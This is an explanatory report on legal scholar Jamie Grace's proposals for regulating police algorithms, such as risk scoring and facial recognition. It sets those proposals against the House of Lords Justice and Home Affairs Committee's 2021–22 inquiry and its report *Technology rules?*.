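# Jamie Grace's evidence to the House of Lords inquiry on new technologies in the justice system

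## Police algorithms, the law and the Lords inquiry in 2021

Jamie Grace, a senior lecturer in law at Sheffield Hallam University, gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into the use of algorithms and other new technologies by the police and the wider justice system. The Justice and Home Affairs Committee, a cross-party group of peers led by Baroness Hamwee, opened the inquiry in May 2021, a month after the committee was formed. The committee published its report, *Technology rules?*, on 30 March 2022. It warned that advanced tools could undermine human rights and put fair trials at risk, according to UK Parliament's *Police use of advanced technologies must not undermine human rights* (2022). The government rejected most of the recommendations in June 2022.

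### The tools in use

A police algorithm is software that analyses data to help police decide whom or where to watch, search, investigate or charge. Grace (2023) writes in *Exploring algorithmic justice for policing data analytics in the United Kingdom* that only a minority of forces in England and Wales used advanced algorithms. The civil liberties organisation Liberty (2021) told the inquiry it had learned through freedom of information requests that 14 forces were using or planning predictive policing, which means using past data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it.

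Some tools, such as Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), scored individuals. *The rapid deployment of new technologies*, a chapter of the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee's 2022 report, describes how HART used machine learning, in which software picks up patterns from past cases, to predict how likely a person was to commit a violent or non-violent offence over the next two years. For a time HART's inputs included Experian Mosaic, a commercial set of postcode data. Postcodes can stand in for ethnicity, and the campaign group Big Brother Watch attacked Durham for using them. Durham later removed the Mosaic data, though Grace notes that accounts differ on why.

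The Metropolitan Police's Gangs Violence Matrix was cruder and used no machine learning. It drew on police intelligence, which could include material from social media, and gave each listed person a score and a colour for the risk of gang-related offending. *'Algorithmic Impropriety' in UK Policing Contexts* (Grace, 2021) describes the response to each colour. Red meant daily activity aimed at the person, under a plan shared between agencies, and an assessment for a Criminal Behaviour Order, a court order meant to stop further offending. Amber meant a similar plan with less frequent activity. Green meant diversion or engagement work, mostly by one agency. In September 2018, 4% of the people listed were rated red, 31% amber and 65% green, and some of those rated green had a harm score of zero.

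Critics objected to who was on the list and who could see it. In the year to May 2018, 82.3% of the people on the Matrix were from Black, Asian and minority ethnic groups, and 55.6% were under 18. In November 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, found breaches of data protection law and issued an enforcement notice. It also fined the London Borough of Newham £145,000 for sharing an unredacted copy with partner organisations. Details of more than 200 people had reached gang members on Snapchat. Some of the people whose details were leaked later became victims of gang violence, though this does not prove that the leak was to blame. Allen (2022) reported in the *New Law Journal* that a review ordered by the Mayor of London led to the removal of about a thousand young black men's names.

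Kent's Evidence-Based Investigative Tool (E-BIT) screened reports of high-volume crimes and ranked them by how solvable they looked, so that the force could assign investigators where they were more likely to succeed. A low ranking made an investigation less likely. E-BIT drew much less public attention than HART or the Matrix, and Grace thinks it deserved more, because the people who stand to lose are victims. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the ban on torture and inhuman treatment, obliges police to investigate serious violent and sexual offences, and an egregious error in doing so can breach it. A force that shelved a serious case on a program's recommendation might commit such an error, though the risk is marginal for a tool built around high-volume crime.

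Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist in real time. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020) describes the system that South Wales Police tested. Officers compile a watchlist, mostly from custody photographs, and the software converts each face on it into a set of numbers. Cameras on a van or a pole then film the street. The software converts each face in the footage in the same way and scores its similarity to those on the watchlist. If a score is above a threshold, which the police can usually change, the system raises an alert, and an officer looks at both images before anyone approaches the person. Lowering the threshold reduces the chance of missing a wanted person but produces more false alarms. If there is no match, the system deletes the face at once. Over about 50 deployments it may have scanned 500,000 faces,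 the overwhelming majority belonging to people of no interest to the police.

Assessments of police facial recognition differ in what they count. Researchers watched six Metropolitan Police trials in 2018 and recorded 42 eligible matches, of which identity checks confirmed eight, a success rate that Liberty gives as 19%. The 42 include 16 alerts that officers reviewed and dismissed, and four people they lost in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, eight were the right person, which is still a poor record. The Home Office's *Written evidence (NTL0055)* instead reports arrests, with more than 60 from the South Wales trials and eight from the Metropolitan ones, but these totals leave out everyone the police stopped by mistake. Liberty also cited research showing that the technology misidentifies women and ethnic minority people more often, and wanted it banned in public spaces however accurate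 the software became.

### The law in the absence of a statute

No Act of Parliament dealt specifically with police algorithms in 2021. The Home Office nevertheless called the legal framework "comprehensive". Grace thought it too general and wanted a dedicated statute.

The common law, which judges have built up case by case, gives police a general power to prevent and detect crime, and forces rely on that power to keep and analyse intelligence about people. But in *Catt v UK* (2019) the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the police's indefinite retention of a peaceful man's records on a domestic extremism database. Grace concludes from the case that the longer a force keeps intelligence on a harmless person, the more likely a court is to find the retention disproportionate.

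Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 governs the handling of personal data for law enforcement. A police force must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. If a decision that affects someone's rights is fully automated, the force must tell the person, who can then have an officer retake it. A force can avoid this last safeguard by leaving the final decision to an officer, as South Wales Police did with its alerts. The Act also treats misleading data as inaccurate, so Grace argues that the Metropolitan Police should have deleted the profiles of people on the Matrix who had no real risk score.

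Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. Police may interfere with it only "in accordance with the law" and in proportion to a legitimate aim. The first condition requires rules clear enough to restrain the officers who apply them. The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to have due regard to equality when they make decisions. The duty covers indirect discrimination, in which a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage.

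People enforce most of this through judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether the tool was a good idea. Someone has to bring the claim, which is hard if they do not know that software contributed to the decision.

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, came near South Wales Police's facial recognition cameras on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. He was not on any watchlist. On the first occasion, the force had loaded 919 people into the system, including 536 suspects, who were in effect everyone suspected of a crime in its area. The cameras ran for eight hours and produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong. Police made two arrests. Bridges sought judicial review with Liberty's support and lost in the Divisional Court in September 2019.

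On 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal unanimously allowed the appeal on three of five grounds, for reasons given in its *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales Press Summary* (2020). The interference with private life was not in accordance with the law, because no clear rules set out where the force could use the cameras or whom it could put on a watchlist, which left individual officers too much discretion. The impact assessment was deficient because it was based on the assumption that the cameras did not infringe Article 8. The force had also breached the equality duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

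That third failing was partly beyond the force's control, because the manufacturer, citing commercial confidentiality, would not release the details an expert needed to test for bias. The judges found the refusal understandable but did not accept it as an excuse, as the civil liberties group Statewatch (2020) points out. A force therefore takes a legal risk when it uses a product it cannot check for bias, and this reasoning applies to much more than cameras.

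Bridges lost on proportionality. The court weighed potentially great benefits against what it considered a minor impact on him. It also declined to decide whether the force had an adequate policy document under the 2018 Act, because the Act was not yet in force at the time of either deployment. It did not find that the software was biased, as there was no clear evidence either way.

Liberty told the inquiry that the Court of Appeal had ruled police use of live facial recognition unlawful, while the Home Office said the court had confirmed that a legal framework existed. The court's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales Order* (2020) supports Liberty's account as far as South Wales is concerned, declaring the force's use unlawful on both dates "and on an ongoing basis". But the fault lay in vague rules, which a force could try to fix by writing clearer ones, and the judges did not forbid the technology.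 They were not asked to decide whether Parliament should legislate, or to consider tools such as HART or E-BIT.

### The West Midlands data ethics committee

In 2019, West Midlands Police and the area's Police and Crime Commissioner, the elected official who holds the force to account, launched a data ethics committee of outsiders to advise on projects from the force's Data Analytics Lab before the force used the resulting tools. The commissioner lists 14 members, including an economist, a retired defence solicitor, a philosopher and a specialist in fraud detection. Marion Oswald, a law academic at Northumbria University, chaired the committee. Grace, the vice-chair, had already co-written the research behind ALGO-CARE, a model framework for algorithmic decisions in policing that the National Police Chiefs' Council has promoted.

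The ethics committee could recommend that the force drop a proposal, but the chief constable was not legally bound by its advice. Grace adds, however, that a chief constable who failed to consider the advice at all might be acting unlawfully.

Its first case shows how much its advice could influence a project. The Lab wanted to score offenders and identify more than 8,000 "high harm" individuals among nearly half a million people known to the force over 20 years. The members asked what would prevent bias against black offenders in such old data, and whether arrests alone would count. The project was on hold while the Lab revised its work. The Lab later said it would profile only people with charges or convictions, though the model might still use police intelligence about them.

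The members did praise one design choice, which was to favour specificity (leaving low-risk people alone) over sensitivity (catching every high-risk person). To explain why this matters, Grace borrows the example of an imaginary airport check, which shows that even a very accurate tool mostly flags the wrong people when what it predicts is rare. The check misses one terrorist in 10,000 and wrongly stops one innocent traveller in 100,000. If 50 of the 50 million passengers in a year are terrorists, it will almost certainly catch them all, but it will also stop about 500 innocent people, so fewer than one in ten of those it stops will be terrorists.

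### How the inquiry worked

According to SCL's *New technologies in law enforcement* (2021), the Committee's remit was broad. New technologies included machine learning, advanced algorithmic tools and autonomous devices, and "application of the law" ran from predicting and preventing offences to punishment and rehabilitation. The inquiry covered England and Wales, but the Committee welcomed evidence from elsewhere. The peers asked which tools were in use, what they should be used to achieve, whether their outputs were reliable and whether users understood them. They also asked who should be accountable for a tool's use, how to monitor that use, and how to make the tool's purchase and results transparent.

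The House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee began oral hearings before it called for written evidence. Its *New technologies and the application of the law* (2021) is the transcript of the first hearing, on 22 June. Such hearings are public, and witnesses can check the transcript before publication and follow up in writing. Asked what the police were using, Carole McCartney, a law professor at Northumbria, said that she could not answer and did not know who could. Sylvie Delacroix, a law professor at Birmingham, explained that crime is hard to predict because nobody has a full record of who commits it. Developers often use arrests as a substitute, but arrests also reflect whom the police choose to pursue. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2021) reported that the peers heard from the people behind the West Midlands scheme on 13 July.

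The House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee opened its call for written evidence on 22 July 2021 and closed it on 5 September. It sent the call to more than 300 potentially interested parties. In *The inquiry and the Committee's work*, the Committee reports that it received 55 written submissions and spoke to 20 witnesses. The closing date was not rigid, since the Home Office's submission is dated 11 November. The Committee publishes the submissions it accepts, each under a number beginning NTL, and cites them in footnotes to its report. The report's account of HART, for example, is based on Liberty's evidence.

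A footnote of that kind shows that the peers used a submission for a particular point. Agreement without a footnote is much weaker evidence of this, because the peers could have got the same idea elsewhere. Oswald was the inquiry's specialist adviser while also chairing the West Midlands ethics committee, and members of that committee helped arrange for the peers to observe one of its meetings.

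## What Grace recommended, and the reasoning behind it

A search did not turn up the text, date or number of Grace's evidence to the Lords, or show whether it was written or oral. The recommendations here come from Grace's other work, written between 2019 and September 2021, and Grace may have put them differently in the evidence or left some out. Throughout that work, Grace wanted the police to be much more open about their algorithms. Grace's view of who should make them more open kept changing between police leaders themselves, the ordinary courts, a judge approving each tool in advance, and Parliament through binding codes.

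### Openness from police leaders

The Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards Written Evidence* includes a submission from Grace dated 17 April 2019. The committee, which advises the prime minister on ethical standards in public office, was examining how artificial intelligence affected those standards. Grace first recommended that police and crime commissioners and senior officers push each other to be more open, over time, about how much they used algorithmic tools and what kind. Grace's second recommendation was that policymakers foster a climate of openness about public protection.

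As worded, both depend on the goodwill of the people whose openness was in doubt. *'Algorithmic impropriety' in UK policing?* (Grace, 2019), published the same year, gives an example of goodwill not producing openness. Kent Police's website had no clear information about E-BIT, its tool for screening crime reports, so victims could not easily find out that software had played a part in shelving their case.

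### Algorithmic impropriety

The article is about how someone could already challenge a police algorithm in court. "Algorithmic impropriety" is Grace's name for uses of such software that break existing public law standards. The phrase adapts "procedural impropriety", which Lord Diplock used in a 1985 case for a public body's failure to follow a fair procedure. Grace says at the outset that the article does not call for a new ground of judicial review, but later describes algorithmic impropriety as a "supplementary ground". In practice a claimant would combine several established grounds and add arguments from human rights, data protection and equality law.

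Grace divides algorithmic impropriety into three elements, one of which is "decisional opacity", where a model is too complex for anyone to follow how it reached a result. This matters because of natural justice, the common law's basic rules of fair procedure. In *Ridge v Baldwin* (1964) Lord Hodson listed the main ones as an unbiased tribunal, notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. People cannot answer a risk score if they do not know it exists, and they can do little to answer it if nobody can explain it to them.

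A court may accept software whose workings are secret if the software only gives advice. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court heard the case of Loomis, who had been sentenced with the help of COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool. The defence could not see how COMPAS worked because that was commercially confidential. The court found no breach of due process, since COMPAS's risk score had not determined the sentence. Grace expected UK courts to reason in much the same way, which would weaken many challenges to police tools.

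A claimant could get round this by showing that officers were treating the advice as the decision. Public bodies must not "fetter" their discretion, which means they must stay willing to listen to someone with something new to say. But people who work with software tend over time to approve whatever it recommends, a habit known as automation bias. If officers had stopped exercising their own judgement, a court could find the practice unlawful even though a human signed off every case. This would be hard to prove, because most of the evidence would be in the force's own records.

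"Data inequality" arises when a model learns from records that were collected unfairly. Grace's example of a successful challenge comes from New Zealand, where in 2005 the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Maori claims under the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, considered offender management software that the authorities used only on Maori. By Grace's account, the software overestimated the risk of reoffending because it relied on a flawed notion of *whanau*, or family, and counted it against the offender. The tribunal found that the department had managed the tool's design and evaluation poorly, and had so breached the treaty principle of actively protecting Maori interests. British claimants have no such treaty and would have to rely on the public sector equality duty and on Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which bans discrimination in the enjoyment of other rights.

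The last element, "accuracy bias", comes from designers' deliberate choices. The clearest case is Durham's HART, which Grace studied with Marion Oswald and two other researchers in 2018. They distinguished a cautious error, which overrates an offender's risk, from a dangerous one, which underrates it. After senior officers saw a series of test models, Durham set the tool to make roughly two cautious errors for each dangerous one. No statistical test can show whether that ratio is right. Grace treats it as a policy decision and argues that a court could examine how the police reached it.

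The usual test for bias in public law is whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of it. A deliberate preference for false alarms would not obviously fail that test, particularly as the courts do not treat a decision-maker's use of expertise as bias. Grace saw more promise in the Data Protection Act 2018, which requires a force to restrict its use of personal data if it cannot establish whether the data are accurate. A force cannot establish whether a prediction about someone is accurate until time has passed, so if a court accepted the argument, the force might have to stop its officers from seeing the score. But a court might also be satisfied with a prediction that was as accurate as possible when the force made it, and no UK court had yet ruled on the point.

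Grace was not hostile to the tools, and thought that criticism of HART for using Experian's postcode data was perhaps overblown. Using commercial data might be a worthwhile compromise, Grace thought, if it made important decisions more accurate. In practice, the Information Commissioner and the police inspectorate shared the role of supervising the police. Grace preferred a single specialist regulator, but did not think that human rights law required one as long as people could bring claims for judicial review.

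### The Predictive Policing (Technology) Bill

The 2021 chapter on algorithmic impropriety goes further. Its most recent sources date from July 2019, so Grace seems to have moved within months from relying on the courts to wanting a statute. Grace objected that Parliament had never specifically authorised machine learning for police intelligence work. Grace wanted Parliament to debate a Predictive Policing (Technology) Bill, partly to clarify the law and partly so that the public would learn from the debate what police forces were doing.

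Grace also looked at local control in the United States, where San Francisco's government could restrict police spending on facial recognition and Oakland had a privacy board to consider such technology. English councils and police and crime commissioners cannot stop a chief constable from buying it, so a binding local veto would have needed legislation too.

Grace only sketches the Bill, suggesting that it could set up an authorisation process through the courts, like the one for surveillance warrants under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The comparison is loose because, for the most intrusive warrants under that Act, a minister decides first and a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must then approve the decision. Grace does not say whether the Bill should copy this arrangement or send applications straight to an ordinary court.

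The test for approval is just as incomplete. Whoever authorised a tool would consider how open the force had been about it, but Grace does not say how to weigh this against the tool's likely benefits or its effect on private life. Openness is a factor because software for managing offenders is not particularly secret. A force can usually explain a scoring system without defeating its purpose, unlike a phone tap, which is useless once the target knows about it. Grace thought that secrecy only made such tools seem ominous and harder to challenge.

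The chapter calls for minimum standards of transparency but does not list them. The nearest thing to a list is one that Grace quotes from Timothy Pitt-Payne, a barrister who advised the Mayor of London's office on the Gangs Violence Matrix. Pitt-Payne wanted a public document that covered:

- the purpose of the Matrix
- the criteria for putting someone on it
- the basis for scoring them
- the practical consequences of a given score
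- the circumstances in which a listing would change or end
- the arrangements for sharing information, both across London and within boroughs.

Someone who read all this would know how the system worked and how to get off it, but not whether they were on it. The list also leaves out error rates, which matter a great deal for a predictive tool.

### A risk-scoring tool under the proposal

Suppose a police force wants to score 300,000 people in its records for their risk of serious violence and assign the 5,000 with the highest scores to offender managers. Grace's sketch doesn't include a detailed procedure, so this example fills the gaps with Pitt-Payne's list and the legal questions the same chapter raises about police tools.

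The force would start by publishing a document that follows Pitt-Payne's model. Existing law already requires some of this. The force must assess the impact on data protection, and Grace thinks the equality duty might require it to gather evidence from the communities the tool would affect most. Pitt-Payne believes human rights law also requires some public information. But these duties are general, and no statute expressly requires a force to publish how it scores people or what follows from a high score.

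The police force would then apply for authorisation. This is the largest change, because existing law does not require a judge to approve the tool. The chief constable can go ahead even if an ethics committee advises against it.

The judge would want to know what goes into the score, including whether it counts arrests that never led to a charge, how far back the records go, and whether the force has removed items that add little to the prediction. Most of these questions already have some basis in law. The Data Protection Act requires the data to be necessary for their purpose. It also requires a force to mark information based on officers' personal assessments and to separate victims from suspects as far as possible. The law normally treats a "spent" conviction as if it had never happened, but Grace points to a 2001 ruling that could exempt work to protect the public, so a force might still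 be able to use old convictions. The proposal would add an outside check on all these points before the tool came into use.

The next issue would be which errors to favour. If the force adopted Durham's ratio and underrated 100 people, it would overrate about 200, some of whom might then receive unwarranted visits from officers. A judge could ask the force to justify the ratio or publish it, but existing law does not set one. Grace argues only that a tool that favours avoiding false alarms is less likely to produce data that count as "misleading" under the Act.

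Approval would cover a particular purpose. If the force later wanted to use the same scores to decide whom to release from custody, it would have to apply again, because Grace wanted new purposes, as well as new technology, to go through the process. Without the Bill, the force would judge for itself whether the new use was lawful, and no outsider would review that judgement unless the regulator intervened or someone sued.

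The proposal helps the individual least. An officer makes the final decision about whom to visit, so the duty to tell people about fully automated decisions does not apply, and the Bill as sketched would not add a duty to tell them about partly automated ones. It would help to notify people whenever AI is "materially used" in a decision that affects them, a recommendation from the Australian Human Rights Commission that Grace describes in a later chapter.

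### Ethics committees and codes

Of these works, that later chapter is the closest in date to the inquiry. Grace wrote it in September 2021, during the inquiry, and published it in 2023. The chapter does not mention the Bill or approval by a judge. In it, Grace calls for statutory codes of practice, with a separate code for each main use of the technology because each use puts different rights at risk.

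Crime mapping can influence where senior officers allow searches without suspicion, and so affects the private lives of everyone who passes through the area. Tools like E-BIT mainly put victims at risk. Live facial recognition at a protest engages freedom of expression and assembly as well as privacy, because it may discourage people from attending. Grace was less worried about running the same software over recorded footage after a serious crime, since the footage already exists and the search may save investigators a lot of time.

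The chapter's example of a risk score is the Think Family database, which Avon and Somerset Police built with Bristol City Council to cover 54,000 families. In June 2021 it flagged about 450 children as at risk of sexual exploitation, and these flags had an accuracy rate of 80%. If that means four flags in five were right, about 90 children were wrongly flagged. Grace infers that the designers preferred to catch risk even if that meant raising false alarms. The 80% figure alone cannot establish this, because it does not show how many at-risk children the database missed.

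The chapter describes the system at the time as self-regulation. Some forces, such as West Midlands and Essex, had independent ethics committees, and there was also guidance, most of it not binding. Grace contributed to both, through the West Midlands committee and the ALGO-CARE framework. The National Police Chiefs' Council's Business Change Council endorsed the framework in November 2018, and its authors presented it to more than 20 police organisations the following year. Freedom of information requests showed that seven forces, including Durham and Kent, had built it into their projects. This is good evidence that forces will take up voluntary guidance, but not that the guidance changed what their tools did.

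Despite that involvement, Grace did not think voluntary measures were enough. Grace's model for stronger rules was a 2020 Dutch ruling on SyRI, a government system that looked for people likely to commit benefit fraud. A court in The Hague found that SyRI breached the right to private life. People could not check how the system reached its results, so those it flagged had no good way to defend themselves, and those it examined and cleared could not tell whether their data had been used on proper grounds. The court added that transparency mattered partly because the system might discriminate without anyone intending it. Grace wanted a binding code to state transparency standards precisely enough for a British court to enforce them in the same way.

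Grace also wanted more analysis of what the police could learn from their own data, along with the money and political will to act on it. West Midlands Police, for example, had analysed its rape investigations and found that the time the lead investigator spent on a case had the strongest influence on whether a suspect was charged.

### Whether Parliament needed to act

Much of Grace's own work supports the objection that general law is enough. The 2019 article lists many arguments that a claimant could use without a new Act. Bridges then won against South Wales Police on human rights, data protection and equality grounds. In August 2020 the Home Office withdrew an algorithm for sorting visa applications after the campaign group Foxglove began a judicial review. The algorithm singled out nationalities with low past success rates for closer scrutiny, which lowered their success rates further.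 Grace concluded from these cases that the Equality Act might in time prove the most effective ground for challenges in court.

But in each case the challengers had found out about the technology. People could see the cameras in the street in Cardiff, but they can't see a risk score in a police database. As Grace put it, "grassroots campaigns cannot target what they know nothing of." Grace was also unsure how long the existing law would last, because the government was reviewing the Human Rights Act and had just made Dominic Raab, a prominent critic of the Act, justice secretary. Courts could rule on particular uses of a technology, but in Grace's view only parliaments could properly impose a moratorium on it.

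These replies make a strong case for compulsory disclosure. Their case for approval by a judge is weaker, because once a force had to disclose its tools, campaigners could challenge the bad ones in court under existing law. Grace does not develop the best argument for approval in advance, which is that a court case comes too late for people whom a faulty tool has already harmed.

The other objection is that fixed rules soon go out of date. Kit Malthouse, the policing minister, told the inquiry that too much bureaucracy could "stand in the way", according to a UK Parliament transcript. Grace partly agreed, accepting that rules for police algorithms must be flexible and will depend heavily on context. But for transparency, Grace wanted clear standards that a court could enforce. A duty to publish what a tool is for and how it scores people would not go out of date quickly, because it would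 apply to both a simple points system and the latest machine learning.

Authorisation is harder to defend against this objection. A force may retrain a model every year on new data, and the 2021 chapter does not specify how much a tool could change before it needed fresh approval. Codes of practice are easier to update than an Act, which may be why Grace came to favour them, but they are also easier to weaken. In summer 2021 the government published a new draft of its surveillance camera code that was much shorter than the old guidance, and civil liberties groups criticised it as too permissive on facial recognition.

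## What the Committee's report adopted

*Technology rules?* recommended combining approaches that Grace had favoured at different times: an Act of Parliament, binding standards, approval for each tool before use, and compulsory publication. The biggest difference from Grace's proposals is that a national body, not a judge, would approve the tools. It is hard to show that the Committee took any of this from Grace, because other people had already proposed much of it.

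### What the peers found

The House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee began with a few technologies in mind, such as predictive policing, facial recognition and the algorithms that sort visa applications, but soon learned of many others. Its report describes a "bot" that runs checks on vetting enquiries for police in the east of England, a Home Office algorithm that flags possible sham marriages, and polygraphs that help to monitor sex offenders on parole. The Serious Fraud Office had used machine learning to screen thousands of documents, saving up to two years compared with reading them by hand. Grace's Bill, which was confined to police intelligence tools, would have left out most of these.

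The peers accepted that such tools could be useful but complained that nobody had proper control of them. All 43 police forces in England and Wales could commission or buy whatever they liked in an opaque market, which the peers called "a new Wild West", according to Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI*. Sellers often refused to explain their products, citing commercial confidentiality. Tools did not have to meet any minimum scientific or ethical standard before the police or courts used them.

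Big Brother Watch's *Written evidence (NTL0037)* gives an example of what could go wrong. Kent Police used PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts where crime will happen, from 2013 to 2018, then dropped it. A superintendent said it had been "challenging" to show whether it had reduced crime. The force had used PredPol for five years without finding out, though that does not prove that the program failed. PredPol's contracts also reportedly required police customers to promote it, so an endorsement from another force was weak evidence that it worked.

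The same submission covers the Offender Assessment System (OASys), which prisons and probation services use to judge how likely someone is to reoffend. By March 2014, staff had completed almost seven million assessments of more than a million offenders. An official analysis that year found that two of the system's predictive algorithms worked less well for black offenders than for white offenders. The government could therefore test a tool for this kind of disparity, but it had no agreed standard for when a disparity was too large.

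Baroness Hamwee told the Lords in a November 2022 debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Rules* (2022), that more than 30 public bodies, initiatives and programmes had some part in governing these technologies. The Committee found that their roles were unclear and often overlapped. Someone with a complaint about a police algorithm might struggle to work out which one to approach.

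There was also no central register of tools, which made it "virtually impossible" to find out where and how the authorities were using particular algorithms, according to UKAuthority's *Lords committee calls for better oversight of AI in justice system*. Grace had raised the same problem, that campaigns cannot target tools they know nothing about. Big Brother Watch gave the example of South Yorkshire Police, which had shared images with a Sheffield shopping centre during a secret trial of facial recognition.

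Baroness Hamwee worried that officials were using the tools without asking whether they produced a justified result. In comments published by UK Parliament, she pointed to the Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted hundreds of branch managers on evidence from faulty accounting software. She acknowledged that the technology was different, but the courts had made the same mistake of assuming that the computer was right.

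### How the proposals would fit together

The Committee wanted Parliament to pass an Act stating general principles for the use of these technologies. Ministers would then make regulations setting minimum standards. The Committee chose this arrangement because it thought a very detailed Act might hold back innovation. Regulations, like the codes of practice that Grace came to favour, are easier to update than an Act, but they are also easier to weaken.

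A single independent national body, with a statutory basis and its own budget, would take over much of the work of checking the tools. The Law Society of Scotland's *Peers warn of risks from unregulated justice system AI* (2022) describes the body's main task as setting standards and giving a "kitemark" to tools that meet them. Forces could introduce only certified tools, but could choose freely among them. After a transition period, the requirement would extend to tools already in use.

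The Committee proposed that the register build on the government's algorithmic transparency standard, a template that public bodies could fill in to describe their algorithms. SCL's *Justice and Home Affairs Committee publishes report on new technologies* (2022) sets out the changes the peers wanted. Taking part would become compulsory, with penalties for bodies that did not complete their entries, and the register would have to be easy to use. It would cover every advanced algorithm used in the application of the law that had direct or indirect implications for individuals. Including indirect implications would bring in crime maps, which affect people only through officers' decisions about where to patrol, and risk scores that an officer reviews before acting.

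The Committee was more tentative about a duty of candour, which would oblige the police to be open about their use of advanced technology. It asked the government to consider what level of candour would be appropriate, but did not draft a duty. The duty could go further than a register if it required a force to answer questions about how it had used a tool in a particular case.

Police forces and other bodies would have to carry out an impact assessment whenever they used an advanced tool in a new context or for a new purpose. The assessment would cover bias, weaknesses in the technology and its data, and the wider effects on society and equality. These bodies would have to update it regularly and open it to public scrutiny. The data protection assessment that existing law required was narrower and less public.

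The peers also wanted compulsory training in how to use each tool, the law that applied to it, the possibility of bias and the need to interpret results cautiously. AIhub's *New technologies in the justice system* (2022) quotes Hamwee's view that humans must be the ultimate decision-makers. This is a safeguard only if the officer knows enough to disagree with the software. Otherwise, automation bias could lead the officer to accept its recommendation without question.

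Finally, local or regional ethics committees would examine how forces used each tool for as long as it was in use. The Committee wanted these panels to be independent and established by statute, with their own secretariat.

If a police force wanted to score 300,000 people for their risk of serious violence, as in the earlier example, the national body would test the tool against the minimum standards, and the force could use the tool only if it passed. The force would still have to assess the likely effects in its own area, train its officers and publish an entry in the register, and its ethics committee could question the plan. The public could see from the register that the tool existed, but people could not find out from it whether they had a high score themselves.

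Certification would not settle how many false alarms to accept in order to catch one more dangerous person. Testers can measure a tool's errors, but how to balance them is a policy decision, as Grace had argued about Durham's HART. Ministers could set a limit in regulations; otherwise the force and its ethics committee would have to decide.

### Comparison with Grace's position

Every entry for Grace in this table comes from Grace's other publications, not from the evidence to the inquiry. "Adopted" means that the Committee recommended much the same thing, whether or not the idea came from Grace.

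| Subject | Grace's position | Committee's recommendation | Result | Source for Grace's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory basis | A dedicated Act, and later a binding code for each main use | An Act of general principles, with detailed regulations | Adopted in another form | 2021 and 2023 chapters |
| Approval before use | Authorisation through the courts | Certification by a national body | Adopted in another form, without the role for judges | 2021 chapter |
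| Published information | Compulsory standards of transparency | A compulsory register, with penalties | Adopted | 2021 and 2023 chapters |
| Ethics committees | Support for independent advisory committees, alongside binding rules | Local or regional committees with a basis in statute | Adopted in another form | 2023 chapter |
| Oversight body | A preference for one specialist regulator | One independent national body | Adopted | 2019 article |

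Grace and the Committee agreed most closely on publication. Both thought that forces should have to disclose their tools, but they differed on enforcement. Grace relied on judicial review, which requires someone to bring a claim. The Committee favoured penalties for missing register entries, which would not require a claimant but would require authorities willing to impose them.

Grace and the Committee were further apart on approval. A judge is well placed to decide whether a force has a lawful reason to use a tool and whether the intrusion is proportionate, but a specialist body is better at finding out whether the software works. The Bridges case involved both kinds of problem. A national body could have refused to certify the facial recognition software until the manufacturer released the details needed to test it for bias. But a certificate would not have given South Wales Police the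 clear rules it lacked on locations and watchlists. Under the Committee's scheme, those rules would have had to come from the regulations and the local impact assessment.

The Committee's rule on new purposes would achieve much of what Grace wanted from repeated authorisation. However, the police force would carry out the new impact assessment itself, whereas Grace wanted an outsider to approve the change of purpose.

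The chapter Grace wrote during the inquiry describes another approach to impact assessment. The Australian Human Rights Commission recommended that public bodies consult the groups a tool is most likely to affect as part of a human rights impact assessment. Those groups would then have a say before a police force decided whether to use the tool, whereas publishing the finished assessment lets them object only after the decision.

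### Whether Grace influenced the report

The House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee's footnotes on the tools in use cite Liberty on HART and the Public Law Project, a legal charity, on the algorithm for detecting sham marriages. Its passage on the technology's benefits cites the Information Commissioner's Office, Avon and Somerset Police and the software company SAS. Neither passage cites Grace, though a footnote elsewhere in the report might.

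Several of the recommendations may have come from sources other than Grace. In 2019 the Law Society of England and Wales proposed a national register of algorithms in justice, in a report that Grace's chapter cites. The Committee took the template for its register from the government. The peers also attended a seminar on institutions and regulation, organised by Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government think tank, and this might have shaped their plan for a national body. They said that others had already called for the duty of candour.

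In some respects, the Committee's package is closer to the European Commission's draft AI law of April 2021 than to Grace's Bill. By Grace's account, the draft would have required risk management, staff training, checks on data, human oversight and standards of accuracy for high-risk tools, including those that assess individuals' risk of offending. The Committee had access to experts on the draft. Edwards, McAuley and colleagues (2021) submitted *Response to Call for Evidence* on 5 September 2021, the month in which Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle, joined the Ada Lovelace Institute to lead its work on the EU proposal. The similarities, including those in the table, do not prove that the Committee copied either the draft or Grace.

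The House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee heard evidence on 12 October 2021 from Karen Yeung, a professor of law and informatics at Birmingham; Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch; and Peter Dawson, the director of the Prison Reform Trust. Campaigners were also pressing the Committee to act, and some wanted to ban certain uses of technology. Liberty asked for a ban on live facial recognition in public spaces, and Big Brother Watch argued that the police should not use AI to analyse the contents of victims' phones. The Committee did not recommend either ban. Its plan would let the police use controversial tools if they met the standards, which is closer to Grace's view that such tools can be worthwhile under proper rules.

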